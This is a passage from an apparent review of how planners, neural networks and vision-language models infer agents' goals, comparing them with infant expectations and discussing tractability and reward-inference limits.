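| One scenario left out | ToMnet-G | 71 | 65 | 73 | 75 | 71 |

In two further splits, Shu and colleagues trained the models on a single type of trial or a single scenario and tested them on the others. They again found little change in BIPaCK's accuracy, while ToMnet-G generalized well in only a few cases.

Even with full training, ToMnet-G's 84% on goal preferences is misleading. It scored 100% when the other object was harder to reach than the preferred one, but only 57% when both took the same effort to reach, as in Woodward's experiment. It had learned that agents avoid the harder obstacle, which is enough to answer the first kind of trial correctly without knowing what the agent prefers. BIPaCK scored 97% on the same equal-effort trials.

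When Shu and colleagues left out the trials in which the surprising ending shows an agent passing through a solid wall, ToMnet-G scored 5%. In nearly every pair, it rated passing through the wall as less surprising than going around it. It had apparently learned that agents take short paths but not that walls block them.

BIPaCK's weakest results came when an obstacle shrank and the agent jumped over it. Its accuracy on these trials was 85% with full training and 75% when the whole efficiency scenario was left out of training. It sometimes predicted that the agent would walk around the wall because it had misjudged the effort of jumping, which an observer has to know to predict the most efficient action.

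These results are better evidence for built-in expectations than HBToM's scores, but they compare one planner with one network from 2021. Later transformers did better than ToMnet-style networks on BIB's preference task, and a network with more varied training might have learned that walls are solid. BIPaCK also has both expectations about agents and knowledge of physics, so its lead does not show how much either contributes. Shu and colleagues add that BIPaCK needs an accurate 3D reconstruction and a model of physics, which an observer of real scenes may not have.

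### When exact inference takes too long

HBToM and BIPaCK choose among a few goals. Blokpoel (2010), in *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable*, examined inverse planning in more complex situations. Baker and colleagues had used three versions of their model, in which an agent has a single goal, changes its goal over time, or pursues subgoals on the way to a final goal. Blokpoel showed that all three are tractable, because each action depends on only a few unknowns.

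But people often pursue several goals at once. In Blokpoel's example, a boy whose stomach is rumbling goes to the kitchen, rejects a sour apple and eats a candy bar. His mother infers that he wanted both to satisfy his hunger and to eat something sweet. If there are 30 things he might want, there are 2^30 possible combinations, or more than a billion.

It may be possible to find the best combination without checking them all, so Blokpoel also proved that the problem is NP-hard. The proof converts 3-SAT, a well-known logic problem, into a goal-inference problem. In 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether a set of statements can be made true or false so that a list of conditions all hold, where each condition mentions at most three of the statements.

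1. Turn each statement into a goal that the agent either has or lacks.
2. Turn each condition into an action that the agent takes only if the condition holds.
3. Suppose that the observer sees the agent take every one of these actions.

A combination of goals that explains all the actions is then a solution to the logic problem. A method that always inferred multiple goals quickly would therefore also solve 3-SAT and every other problem in the class NP quickly, and nobody has found such a method. "Quickly" here means in polynomial time, or time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

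Blokpoel and colleagues later worked out which restrictions would make the problem tractable. Zeppi and Blokpoel (2017), in *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable*, summarize the results:

| Restrictions that hold together | Is goal inference tractable? |
|---|---|
| Few observed actions, few options for each action, few goals at once | No |
| Few observed actions, few options for each action, few candidates for each goal | No |
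| Few goals at once, few candidates for each goal | Yes |
| One explanation much more probable than all others, few candidates for each goal | Yes |

Limiting the number of simultaneous goals is not enough. Three goals with a thousand candidates each give a billion combinations, while three goals with five candidates each give only 125.

These theorems treat the probability of each action under each goal as already known. A real observer has to find it by planning, which takes more time. HBToM saves some of this time by planning only from the squares the agent visited and those next to them.

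Blokpoel argues that even approximating the most probable explanation is intractable in general. He adds that if people do approximate, then the approximation method is the real theory of how they infer goals, and researchers have to show that it is fast enough. The theorems concern the hardest cases, though, so a shortcut could still work well on the cases people usually meet.

### Which infant expectations could supply the restrictions

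Both tractable combinations require few candidates for each goal. Zeppi and Blokpoel looked for a source of this restriction in culture, since imitation, teaching and social norms make people more alike. They found none, because people with the same goals may still have a very large number of them.

The object-goal expectation could supply part of this restriction, because it excludes every place on the floor as a possible goal. Treating goals as kinds of object shortens the list further, as does removing objects the agent can't reach. These expectations help less in a supermarket, where a shopper can reach thousands of objects.

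An observer can also consider only a few of the possible goals. The block-stacking model of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues evaluates only a few words that the letters suggest, and it is nearly as accurate as exact inference with a fraction of the computation. Zeppi and Blokpoel point out that picking out the relevant goals from all possible ones is notoriously hard. In the block task, the letters on the table make it easier.

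Expecting efficiency can help make one explanation much more probable than the others. In the example with goals A and B, the probability that the best explanation was wrong was 0.02 when β was 1, but 0.40 when β was 0.1. An observer who expects efficiency can therefore rule out most goals after a few steps, if the agent really is efficient.

HBToM and BIPaCK assume that an agent pursues one object at a time. None of the infant expectations described so far limits how many goals an agent pursues at once. Most of the experiments show an agent with a single goal, so they don't test whether infants would consider two.

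Expecting agents to differ from each other adds possibilities to consider, but it need not make inference slow. HBToM treats each agent separately, so with three people and five toys it considers 3 × 5 = 15 pairs of an agent and a toy instead of all 125 combinations. This shortcut doesn't work when the agents interact, because what one does then depends on what the other wants.

### Planners that get their models elsewhere

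The greatest practical weakness of HBToM is that somebody has to write down the rules of its world. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, give most of this work to a language model. Their system, LIRAS, works in four stages:

1. A language model reads a description of the situation and writes the rules of the environment as a program, including the kinds of object and what each action does.
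2. It writes a model of the agent, which lists possible goals, rewards and costs and specifies what the agent can see.
3. A vision-language model, which takes images together with text, identifies the object in each grid square of each video frame. The system works out the agent's actions from the changes between frames.
4. An inverse planner infers what the agent wants or believes.

The language model chooses the candidate goals, so LIRAS does not have to assume that goals are objects. The expectation of efficiency is still built into the planner, which always assumes Boltzmann rationality.

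Some of the tests used mazes in which a player needs coloured keys to get through doors and reach a gem. Ying and colleagues showed the same videos with different written rules. A key might open one door of its own colour, every door of that colour or only a door of another colour, or a door might need two keys. The same trip to a red key can then point to different gems, depending on the rule, which is given only in the text.

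LIRAS uses Gemini 2.0 Flash for stages 1 to 3, and it matched people's judgements substantially better than that model did alone. In an ablation, Ying and colleagues kept the first three stages but had the language model answer the question directly instead of using the planner, and the match became significantly worse. This is good evidence that the planner contributes to the match, but it does not separate the effect of the efficiency expectation from that of the rest of Bayesian inference.

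Ying and colleagues had to tell the system the size of the grid and the available actions. They also had it read the pictures square by square because vision-language models were unreliable on whole scenes. The models they compared it with, including OpenAI's o3, date from 2024 and 2025, so the results don't show whether a planner would improve on the strongest models of late 2026.

A planner can also get its model of the world from a physics simulator, as BIPaCK does for a single agent. SIMPLE, which *PHASE* (2021) introduced, does the same for two agents that may help or hinder each other. *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares SIMPLE with people on the PHASE dataset of 500 animations. In each animation, two shapes with a limited field of view move around walls and push or pull circles towards coloured landmarks. Some circles are too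 heavy for one shape to move alone.

SIMPLE has 36 possible goals. Sixteen are to move a circle to or away from a landmark, sixteen are to get one of the shapes to or away from a landmark, and four are to approach or avoid the other shape. SIMPLE can therefore infer goals about places, which HBToM rules out.

Two agents with 36 possible goals each give 1,296 pairs, before the observer considers how strong the agents are or how they feel about each other. SIMPLE does not check them all:

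1. It proposes 15 hypotheses, each specifying both agents' goals, attitudes and strengths. Goals that an agent has reached or come closer to are more likely to be among them.
2. It simulates what would happen under each hypothesis and compares the result with the video.
3. It picks a short stretch of the video, usually one where the simulation went wrong, and proposes a new hypothesis from that stretch.
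4. It accepts or rejects the new hypothesis according to how well it explains the whole video, and repeats the process for six rounds.

On 100 test videos, people identified the agents' goals correctly 78% of the time and their relationship (friendly, neutral or adversarial) 89% of the time. SIMPLE was the most accurate of the models tested. In three of the four types of scene, its accuracy on goals did not differ significantly from people's. The exception was scenes where the agents compete for the same circle, in which SIMPLE scored 59% and people scored 76%. With so few videos of each type, the lack of a significant difference in the other scenes does not show that SIMPLE is as accurate as people.

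SIMPLE's probabilities for the goals also correlated with people's answers at 0.82. The other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model from 2025, all scored below 0.6. But Gemini received the animations, whereas SIMPLE received the exact path of every shape.

A version of the planner without the physics simulator usually detected when two agents were ignoring each other, but it identified their goals in those scenes only 35% of the time. It could not account for, for example, whether an agent was strong enough to push a circle to a landmark. Judging whether an action is an efficient way to reach a goal requires knowing what the agent can physically do.

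SIMPLE appears to use the same simulator that generated the videos. If so, its assumptions about how agents plan are true by construction, an advantage that an observer of real people would lack. Ying and colleagues partly address this by having three people control the shapes by hand. Viewers rated the behaviour in these videos and the generated ones as almost equally human-like (4.06 and 3.98 out of 5), but the main comparison used only generated videos.

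SIMPLE also takes a lot of computation, since it runs a full simulation of both agents planning their moves for each hypothesis. Ying and colleagues doubt that people do anything like this when they understand a scene at a glance. They suggest training a neural network to reproduce the planner's answers directly. The network would then learn its expectations about agents from a model that has them built in, and could interpret new actions without planning.

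## What general-purpose pretrained models expect of agents

Developers train general-purpose models on large collections of text, pictures and sometimes video before giving them any particular task. These collections contain many examples of people reaching for things and many explanations of why they did so. A model could therefore acquire expectations about agents without anyone building them in. But the collections also contain psychology textbooks, so a model may be able to describe Woodward's reaching experiment correctly and still have no expectation about what a hand will reach for in a new scene.

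Most of the tests so far use vision-language models.

### Learning about animacy first

Treger and Ullman (2025), in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, asked whether a network predicts behaviour better if it first learns to tell animate things from inanimate ones, as infants seem to. They built scenes from icons, with two objects at the top and an actor at the bottom that was either animate, such as a girl, or inanimate, such as a suitcase. The actor went to one object, the objects swapped places, and the network had to predict whether the actor would go left or right next. Treger and Ullman set the rule that animate actors always went to the same object again and inanimate ones always returned to the same side.

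The prediction takes two steps:

1. BLIP, a pretrained image model, turns each frame into a list of what is where, such as "cake", "bag", "girl".
2. BERT, a pretrained language model, reads the lists for all the frames and predicts left or right.

Treger and Ullman trained a "naive" network on only these lists and a "cognitive" network on the lists plus a label, as in "animate girl". The cognitive network had to learn from the examples what the label implies. The results were similar when strings of zeros and ones replaced the words, so the network was not relying on what BERT had already learned about the word "animate".

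| Task | What was new in the test | Accuracy with the label | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next move, 320 training examples | Objects | 100% | About 80% |
| The same, 1,280 examples | Objects | 100% | 87% |
| Predict after seeing how the actor behaves, 640 examples | Objects | Nearly 100% | 58% |
| The same, after 640 more examples | Objects | 100% | 75% |
| The same, retrained with unfamiliar actors | Objects and actors | 100% | 65% |
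| The same, retrained with the scene turned upside down | Layout | Nearly 100% | 68% |

These differences are large, but much of the gain comes from information in the label. The label shows whether the actor is animate, so the network only has to work out where the actor went and where its object is now. In a further experiment, every actor was animate and had a favourite object, and the label named that object, as in "girl with goal cake". The network then only had to find the cake. It scored 100%, against about 82% for the network that had to work out each actor's favourite.

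A fairer experiment gave neither network the label at test time. Instead, two extra opening frames showed whether the actor moved by itself. The cognitive network first learned to classify actors from these frames, using 320 examples, and then learned the prediction task from another 640. After these 960 examples, its predictions were nearly perfect. The naive network, which received all the frames at once, scored about 60% after 640 examples, 74% after 1,280 and 85% with the largest training set.

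The staged network had other help, though. Its first stage of training supplied the correct type of each actor, which nobody tells an infant, and Treger and Ullman chose that stage because they knew the distinction mattered. Training a network first on an irrelevant distinction, such as red actors versus blue ones, would show how much of the gain came from the concept and how much from the extra training.

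Treger and Ullman suggest that early concepts help because discovering a useful concept can be a demanding part of learning, and because two simple rules are easier to learn than one complicated rule that combines them. They propose training the visual part of large models on such concepts, but leave open whether the benefit would carry over from icons to real scenes.

### Eight models and 200 adults

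Treger and Ullman also tested eight vision-language models without giving them any such lessons. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, and the newest of the eight from early 2026. The models and 200 adults, each of whom watched one video, did a version of Woodward's task:

1. Two objects appear at the top of the screen. In 100 videos, an animate actor such as a girl or a dog enters and goes to one of them. In another 100, a pendulum hits an inanimate actor such as a ball, which rolls to one of them.
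2. The screen turns grey, and the objects reappear with their places swapped.
3. The observer chooses which of two pictures comes next. One shows the actor at the same object in its new place, and the other shows it on the same side as before.

The models received up to ten still frames from each video, followed by the two pictures. They were prompted for a choice, a short explanation and the name of an object in the video.

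Treger and Ullman count the same object as the correct choice when the actor is animate and the same side as the correct choice when it is inanimate. An observer that always chose the same object would score 100% on the animate videos and 0% on the inanimate ones, so the two scores have to be read together. The last column of the table shows how many percentage points more often each observer chose the same object when the actor was animate than when it was inanimate. This difference is zero for an observer that treats both kinds of actor alike.

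| Observer | Correct, animate | Correct, inanimate | Difference in same-object choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 75% | 81% | 56 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85% | 88% | 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 90% | 53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 58% | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 94% | 31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 50% | 3 |
| Qwen VL Max | 48% | 49% | −3 |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 60% | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41% | 47% | −12 |

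The newer or larger model from each company treated the two kinds of actor very differently, and the other four did not. With 100 videos, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, and most of the scores in the bottom four rows are in that range.

Treger and Ullman draw a more pessimistic conclusion. All eight models could identify whether an actor was animate, with an average accuracy of 98%, but most did not predict its behaviour accordingly. Treger and Ullman count six models that scored between 35% and 53% on animate actors, although their table shows five. Four of those five are the older or smaller model of their pair. The fifth, Claude Opus 4.6, evidently used the distinction, since it chose the same object for 37% of animate actors but only 6% of inanimate ones. However, it also strongly tended to predict that any actor would return to the same side.

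Calling the object-goal answers "correct" is also generous, because the video fits an object goal and a place goal equally well, as with the ball and the bear. The choice reveals the observer's prior. Among the adults, 75% chose the object and the rest chose the side, so Qwen 3.5 Plus's 85% suggests a stronger expectation of object goals, not better reasoning. Treger and Ullman also compare the models with infants, who they say reached about 75% in Woodward's experiment. But Woodward measured how long infants looked, so her results contain no percentage of correct predictions.

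The four better models might not have needed the concept of an agent. Only the inanimate actors appeared with a pendulum, so a model could have learned that an object that is hit again will move the same way as before. The animate actors were recognizable people and animals, whose habits are widely described online. Tests with a self-moving ball and a girl pushed along by a pendulum would distinguish these explanations. The results show that by early 2026 some general-purpose models expected cartoon people and animals to keep going to the same objects, but not that the models would expect this of an unfamiliar shape, as five-month-olds did of a self-propelled box.

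### Pictures and stories about people

Models also do well at saying what someone in a picture intends. In *Vision Language Models See What You Want but Not What You See*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2024) tested 37 models on IntentBench, which has 100 questions about single pictures, mostly of ambiguous real-life situations. All scored above the 25% expected from guessing. Larger models tended to do better, and GPT-4o came close to a group of college students.

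A single picture cannot test the object-goal expectation, because it does not show an earlier choice or a swap of the objects' positions. It also cannot show whether an agent takes a shorter path once an obstacle is gone. A model trained on many captioned photographs could describe someone holding a watering can beside a flower bed as intending to water the flowers, just because these things usually appear together. Gao and colleagues accept that similar pictures may be common in the models' training data and that such associations may be enough to recognize an intention.

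The same models all did no better than chance on an unfamiliar test in which they had to work out how a group of cans looked to a doll facing it from another angle. Their scores on the two tests were almost uncorrelated (0.03). This fits the suspicion that familiar scenes helped the models identify intentions. However, the tests also measure different abilities, and imagining a rotated scene is hard for reasons unrelated to goals.

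*Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger benchmark with a more direct check for shortcuts. It tested 230 models on twelve abilities, including understanding what others want. On those questions, OpenAI's o1 scored 87.5% and GPT-4o 85.2%, compared with 82.0% for people. Other models' scores varied widely, including 81.0% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 73.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 24.1% for a version of Llama 3.2. The benchmark groups this ability with abstract reasoning that develops late in childhood, so a high score is little evidence that a model has the expectations infants have in their first year.

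To check for shortcuts, Li, Gao and colleagues altered the pictures for 45 of the benchmark's questions so that the opposite answer became correct, and left the wording alone. A model that relies on familiar pictures instead of understanding what the question is about should get only the original version right. GPT-4o did well on the originals and worse than chance on the altered versions. The 45 pairs did not test intentions alone, so GPT-4o may have relied on shortcuts less when judging what people want, but its 85.2% could still partly reflect them. The check is worth repeating on a newer model, since some of GPT-4o's successors passed the Woodward-style task that it failed.

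*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compares models such as GPT 5.3 and Gemini 3 Flash with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The most relevant of its six tasks asks what characters in short stories believe or feel. Larger models made mistakes similar to those of more able children, while the smallest models' mistakes were closer to those of less able children. But the text of a story can contain most of what the model needs to answer, even more than a picture does, and the task doesn't require inferring a goal from movement.

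Tan and colleagues also note that their questions are publicly available and may be in some models' training data. One small model, InternVL 4B, scored anywhere from 40.5% to 59.5% on the stories depending on how the researchers worded the prompt. A single low score from such a model may therefore reflect the prompt more than the model's ability.

### Shapes and simple figures

Animated shapes have no faces or familiar habits, so they make better tests of whether a model can infer goals from movement. The early results were poor. *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus, on still pictures from two earlier experiments with people.

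In the first experiment, an astronaut crosses different kinds of terrain to collect care packages. If she takes a detour to avoid one terrain, it must be tiring to cross, and if she crosses it for one package but not another, she must value that package more. This reasoning is the naive utility calculus that ten-month-olds seem to use. The models' ratings barely followed people's. The coefficients were at most 0.16 for how tiring each terrain was and 0.39 for how much she valued each package, where a value near 1 would mean close agreement.

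In the other experiment, a blue agent moves boxes around while a red agent tries to reach a star, and the observer judges whether blue is helping or hindering red. Individual people agreed closely with the average person (0.93), but no model scored above 0.19. Claude 3 Opus tended to give the opposite of people's answers (−0.25).

These failures may have had little to do with goals. Most of the models could not reliably count the care packages, and even GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus had trouble counting one to three boxes. A model that cannot locate the boxes cannot determine whether one is in red's way. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues attribute part of the poor performance to weak vision. The models they tested are also about three years old now.

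They also argue that the models could hardly have memorized the answers, because the human ratings are in separate data files that someone would have to match to the pictures. This is a good argument when the answers are hundreds of numerical ratings, but it does not apply to Woodward's experiment, whose result fits into one sentence and appears in many textbooks.

On the PHASE animations, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) matched people's judgements less closely than the planner SIMPLE did. Ying and colleagues report that Gemini did particularly badly when two shapes competed for the same circle, and they suspect that it misunderstood the physics. Two shapes pulling a circle in opposite directions can look much like two shapes moving it together. A smaller network trained on PHASE mistook competition for cooperation and never recognized a competing pair as adversaries.

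The newest models tested on such animations, available by August 2026, appear in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to describe twelve well-known clips of two moving triangles. In some clips, one triangle chases or follows the other; in others, one coaxes, mocks or deceives the other; and in the rest, both drift at random. Three other language models rated each description from 0 to 5 for how much intention it attributed to the triangles and from 0 to 3 for how well it fitted the clip.

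| Clips | Intention (0 to 5) | Fit (0 to 3) | Distance from adults' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chasing or following | 1.97 | 1.98 | 0.51 |
| Coaxing, mocking or deceiving | 2.31 | 0.94 | 2.13 |
| Random drifting | 0.92 | 2.57 | 0.88 |

The models described a chase roughly as adults do. They scored far below adults on the clips that call for attributing thoughts and feelings, where adults average 4.3 for intention and 1.7 for fit. The clips date from 2000 and many papers describe them, but models that had memorized those descriptions should have done best on the thoughts-and-feelings clips, where these models did worst.

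The way the clips were presented complicates the result. Each clip was shown as a single picture containing 16 small frames. When the frames were numbered, five of the nine models followed the expected order, attributing the most intention to the coaxing and mocking clips, less to the chases and the least to random movement. None did so without the numbers, apparently because the models lost track of the order of events. Video might therefore produce better descriptions.

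Zhang and colleagues also played the clips backwards to four of the models, and the average scores for the coaxing and mocking clips hardly changed. They take this as a sign that the models match patterns of movement without following what happens. The evidence would be weaker for a chase, because a chase played backwards still looks like a chase, with the pursuer and pursued swapped. A detour around a wall would be a better test, since only one end of the path can be the goal.

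### Knowing something and using it

The same nine models did a task in which a "director" sits across a table and asks for a block to be moved. A screen hides one block from the director but not from the model. If the hidden block is the largest, a request for "the largest block" must mean the largest one the director can see. The models were correct 71% of the time when listing the blocks the director could see, but they chose the right block to move only 12% of the time, and usually chose the hidden one. Gemini 3.0 Pro chose correctly in all twelve scenes, while seven models chose incorrectly in all of them.

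The models could see well enough and understood the instruction. When Zhang and colleagues removed the screen or moved the director to the model's side, all seven models they retested chose the right block in at least 11 of 12 scenes. Some models also improved when they were asked first what the director could see, and then which block to move. Gemini 3.5 Flash went from 0 to 12 correct and GPT-5.5 from 0 to 10, but GPT-5.4 stayed at 0.

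This resembles what Treger and Ullman found in the older models, which recognized a girl as animate but did not use that to predict her behaviour. A model can evidently have knowledge about agents but not apply it until it is asked about it. A prompt that mentions goals or preferences may therefore produce an expectation that the model would not have used by itself, whereas infants in looking-time experiments get no such reminder.

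### Models that predict or generate video

Researchers do not need to prompt a model that predicts video, because they can measure its prediction errors, as they do with small networks trained on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB).

Researchers have mostly used this method to study physics. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (November 2026) applies it to V-JEPA, a family of models that learn by predicting missing parts of videos. Some of the models were trained on large collections of natural video, and others on recordings from young children's point of view. The study measures surprise over a whole video and at the time and place where something impossible happens. The second measure can show whether the surprise comes from that event. The same check would suit goal attribution, where the surprise should come when the agent turns towards the wrong object.

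Video generation can test whether a model can predict an action from a goal. *MindWorldBench* (September 2026) gives a generator a starting picture and a description of what a character has in mind, without naming any action. Most other benchmarks name the action, so a model can pass by depicting that action. A generator told only that a character is thirsty would have to infer that she should pick up the glass. Changing the character's thoughts while keeping the picture the same should change what she does. This tests the likelihood in Bayes' rule, but not whether the model can infer the goal from the action.

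Neither study tests the object-goal expectation or the efficiency expectation. Nobody appears to have published a test of a late-2026 vision-language model or video predictor on BIB-style videos. The failures of models from 2023 to 2025 therefore don't show what the strongest current models can do, especially since newer models did much better on the Woodward-style task.

### Controls for familiar scenes and experiments

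A convincing test would use randomly generated shapes that have no names and no known habits. The shapes would swap places in half the trials and stay where they were in the other half, so a wrong prediction there would reveal a problem with seeing or remembering the scene. The prompt would ask only which picture comes next, without words such as "want", "goal" or "agent", and the correct picture would come first as often as second.

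Even with new shapes, a model that has read about Woodward's experiment could recognize it when two objects change places and answer "the same object" from memory. To detect this, researchers could borrow the opening scenes that Woo showed to three-month-olds, some of which suggest that the agent's goal is a place rather than an object. The table shows what different observers should predict after the objects' final swap.

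| What the shape did in the opening scenes | Observer that infers goals and expects objects | Observer that recites Woodward's result | Observer that expects the last movement again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went by itself to one object in one place | Same object | Same object | Same side |
| Went by itself to one object in two places | Same object | Same object | Last side |
| Went by itself to one place, whichever object was there | Same place | Last object | Same side |
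| Rolled to one object in one place after something hit it | Same side if hit again | Same object, unless it remembers the rod | Same side |

The third row is the most useful for detecting recitation, because the remembered answer is wrong there. The first row shows whether the model favours objects when the evidence is ambiguous. Giving some of the self-moving shapes and some of the pushed ones a human appearance would show whether the model relies on how a shape looks or how it moves.

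The efficiency expectation needs a separate test because none of the Woodward-style videos contains an obstacle. Researchers could adapt Liu and Spelke's experiment with jumps by showing a shape going around a wall to reach an object, then shortening the wall. A model that expects efficiency should be surprised if the shape still takes the long way round, but less surprised if the wall had never been in its way. A model that merely finds long curves unusual should be equally surprised in both cases.

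## When the expectations produce wrong inferences

A model could pass all of these tests and still draw wrong conclusions about real people, who misjudge risks, overlook things and give in to temptation. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. An observer who assumed she had chosen well would have to conclude that she wanted to lose sleep and miss the deadline.

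If the observer drops the assumption that people choose well, some other assumption is needed to learn from the student's behaviour both what she wants and how she decides.

### Behaviour does not separate goals from ways of choosing

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent by a reward function and a planner. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. Their argument runs as follows:

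1. Suppose the observer already knows the whole policy, meaning what the agent would do in every situation. Watching for longer then adds nothing.
2. The policy depends only on the combination of reward function and planner. Every reward function fits it, because some planner turns that reward function into exactly this policy. One such planner ignores the reward function altogether.
3. The observer therefore needs another way to choose among the combinations. The obvious candidate is Occam's razor, which favours the combination that the shortest computer program can produce.
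4. Any combination that fits can be used to compute the policy, so the policy's shortest program is at most slightly longer than the combination's. A few more lines turn the policy into an absurd combination that also fits.
5. Some absurd combinations are therefore among the simplest, and Occam's razor does not rule them out.

Suppose an agent always goes to a ball and never to a toy bear. The table shows four combinations that fit.

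| What the agent wants | How it chooses | Value of going to the ball | Value of going to the bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ball | Takes the best action | 1 | 0 |
| To avoid the ball | Takes the worst action | −1 | 0 |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed rule | 0 | 0 |
| To make exactly the movements it makes | Takes the best action | 1 | 0 |

The agent in the second row reliably chooses the worst action and wants the opposite of what it seems to want. Its description is only two minus signs longer than the first agent's. Likewise, changing the signs of both β and Q in the formula for Boltzmann rationality leaves exp(β × Q) unchanged. HBToM excludes such agents because all its values of β are positive.

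The shortest way to compute the fixed rule in the third row may be to plan a route to the ball, without labeling the ball a goal, rather than to store a long list of movements. Orseau and colleagues could tell agents from devices only because they limited devices to much simpler rules.

Armstrong and Mindermann's proof assumes a programming language that can express operations such as negation briefly. They also conjecture that the combination most people would consider reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. They point out that human biases are numerous and vary in strength, and that people disagree about what is rational. The main conclusion needs only a tie between a goal and its opposite, so it doesn't depend on this conjecture.

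All four combinations predict the same movements, but a robot built to help the agent needs to know which is true. It should bring the ball closer in the first case and take it away in the second. If the robot assumes nothing about the planner, then whatever it does, some reward function that fits the behaviour would make its loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

People often agree about what others want, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation. The efficiency expectation is a good candidate for such an assumption because it excludes the agent that always chooses the worst action. But the argument does not show that this expectation is innate. A baby who reaches for a toy has some access to both what she wants and what she does, so she could learn from her own case how the two are related, as Woodward's account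 suggests.

### Adding assumptions or other evidence

One reply is to assume that agents choose fairly well and to learn their particular biases from data. Shah and colleagues tested this with twelve kinds of simulated agent in mazes of 14 by 14 squares. Some agents were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some misjudged the risk of slipping. Half also chose with random noise.

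A neural network served as the planner, and a program adjusted both the network and the estimated rewards until together they reproduced 8,000 demonstrations. In one version, the network first learned to plan optimally and then adapted to the agent. In another, the program received the rewards for 7,000 of the demonstrations, used them to learn how the agent planned, and inferred the rewards for the other 1,000.

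The table shows how much reward an optimal planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Method | Agents without noise | Noisy agents | All agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming optimal choice | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network, assuming Boltzmann rationality | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Network that starts out optimal and adapts | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Network that learns from known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
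| Network that adapts with no starting assumption | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Exact planner, assuming near-optimal choice | 96 | 48 | 72 |

The fifth row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. With no starting assumption, the program predicted an optimal agent's moves in new mazes better than the version that started out optimal (72% against 64%), yet the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. It scored exactly the same for all twelve kinds of agent, which suggests that the network learned the agents' behaviour but inferred rewards unrelated to it.

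Learning the biases loses some accuracy, because the network only approximates planning. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning. Their figures support this only for agents without noise, where the exact planner was clearly best. The agents also had the same bias in every maze, whereas real people may be overconfident about deadlines and cautious about money.

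Another reply is to use evidence other than behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. She calls, so whoever has the better cards wins the money. She may want the money and have worked out from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and his confidence has convinced her that his hand is better. These opposite goals lead to the same call, but the calculations behind them differ. Someone who could see whether Alice was working from the cards or from Bob's manner could tell which goal she had. That requires knowing what the parts of her reasoning represent, which is hard to discover in a brain.

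### How wrong the assumed way of choosing can be

Even a good theory of how people decide will be slightly wrong. Misspecification is a mismatch between how an observer assumes an agent chooses and how it really chooses. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* whether a small mismatch can cause a large error in the inferred reward. They measured the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different.

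In the worst case, a slightly wrong model of an agent can lead an observer to infer a badly wrong reward. When actions vary continuously, as steering angles do, then for any set of demonstrations there is an agent that differs from the assumed model as little as one likes, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. Such an agent would be very odd, though, because it would favour the exact steering angles in the demonstrations and almost never choose the angles right beside them.

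Under a further condition, a small mismatch can do only limited harm:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average mismatch

The number c measures how sharply the probability of the agent's actions falls as the supposed reward moves away from the best-fitting one. For a given c, halving the mismatch halves the limit on the error. The condition is roughly that raising the reward for an action never makes the agent less likely to choose it. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla when the chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails.

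The guarantee can be very loose. For an agent with false beliefs about what its actions do, the mismatch is at most 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) / (1 − γ)² times the size of the error in those beliefs, where γ is how much the agent values a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.9, this factor is 800. With γ = 0.99, it is 80,000.

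Their experiments are therefore more reassuring than the formula. In one, ten people played a game in which they tried to land a spacecraft on a pad, and often crashed because they did not allow enough for gravity. Hong and colleagues tried to infer the pad's position from an imitation of this play. The error shrank steadily as they moved their assumed model of the player from near-perfect play towards the human play. But they inferred only one number, in one game. Their theorems also assume that one reward function fits the behaviour best, so they do not address Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

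Skalse and Abate (2022) asked in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* which mismatches do no harm, given unlimited data. An observer might need to know only which policies are best for the agent, or might need to rank all policies from best to worst.

| Assumed way of choosing | Mismatches that still reveal the best policies | Mismatches that still reveal the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
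| Always takes a best action | None | None: even a correct model does not reveal it |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any agent that sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Only a wrong value of β |
| Maximum causal entropy, in which the agent also values randomness | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

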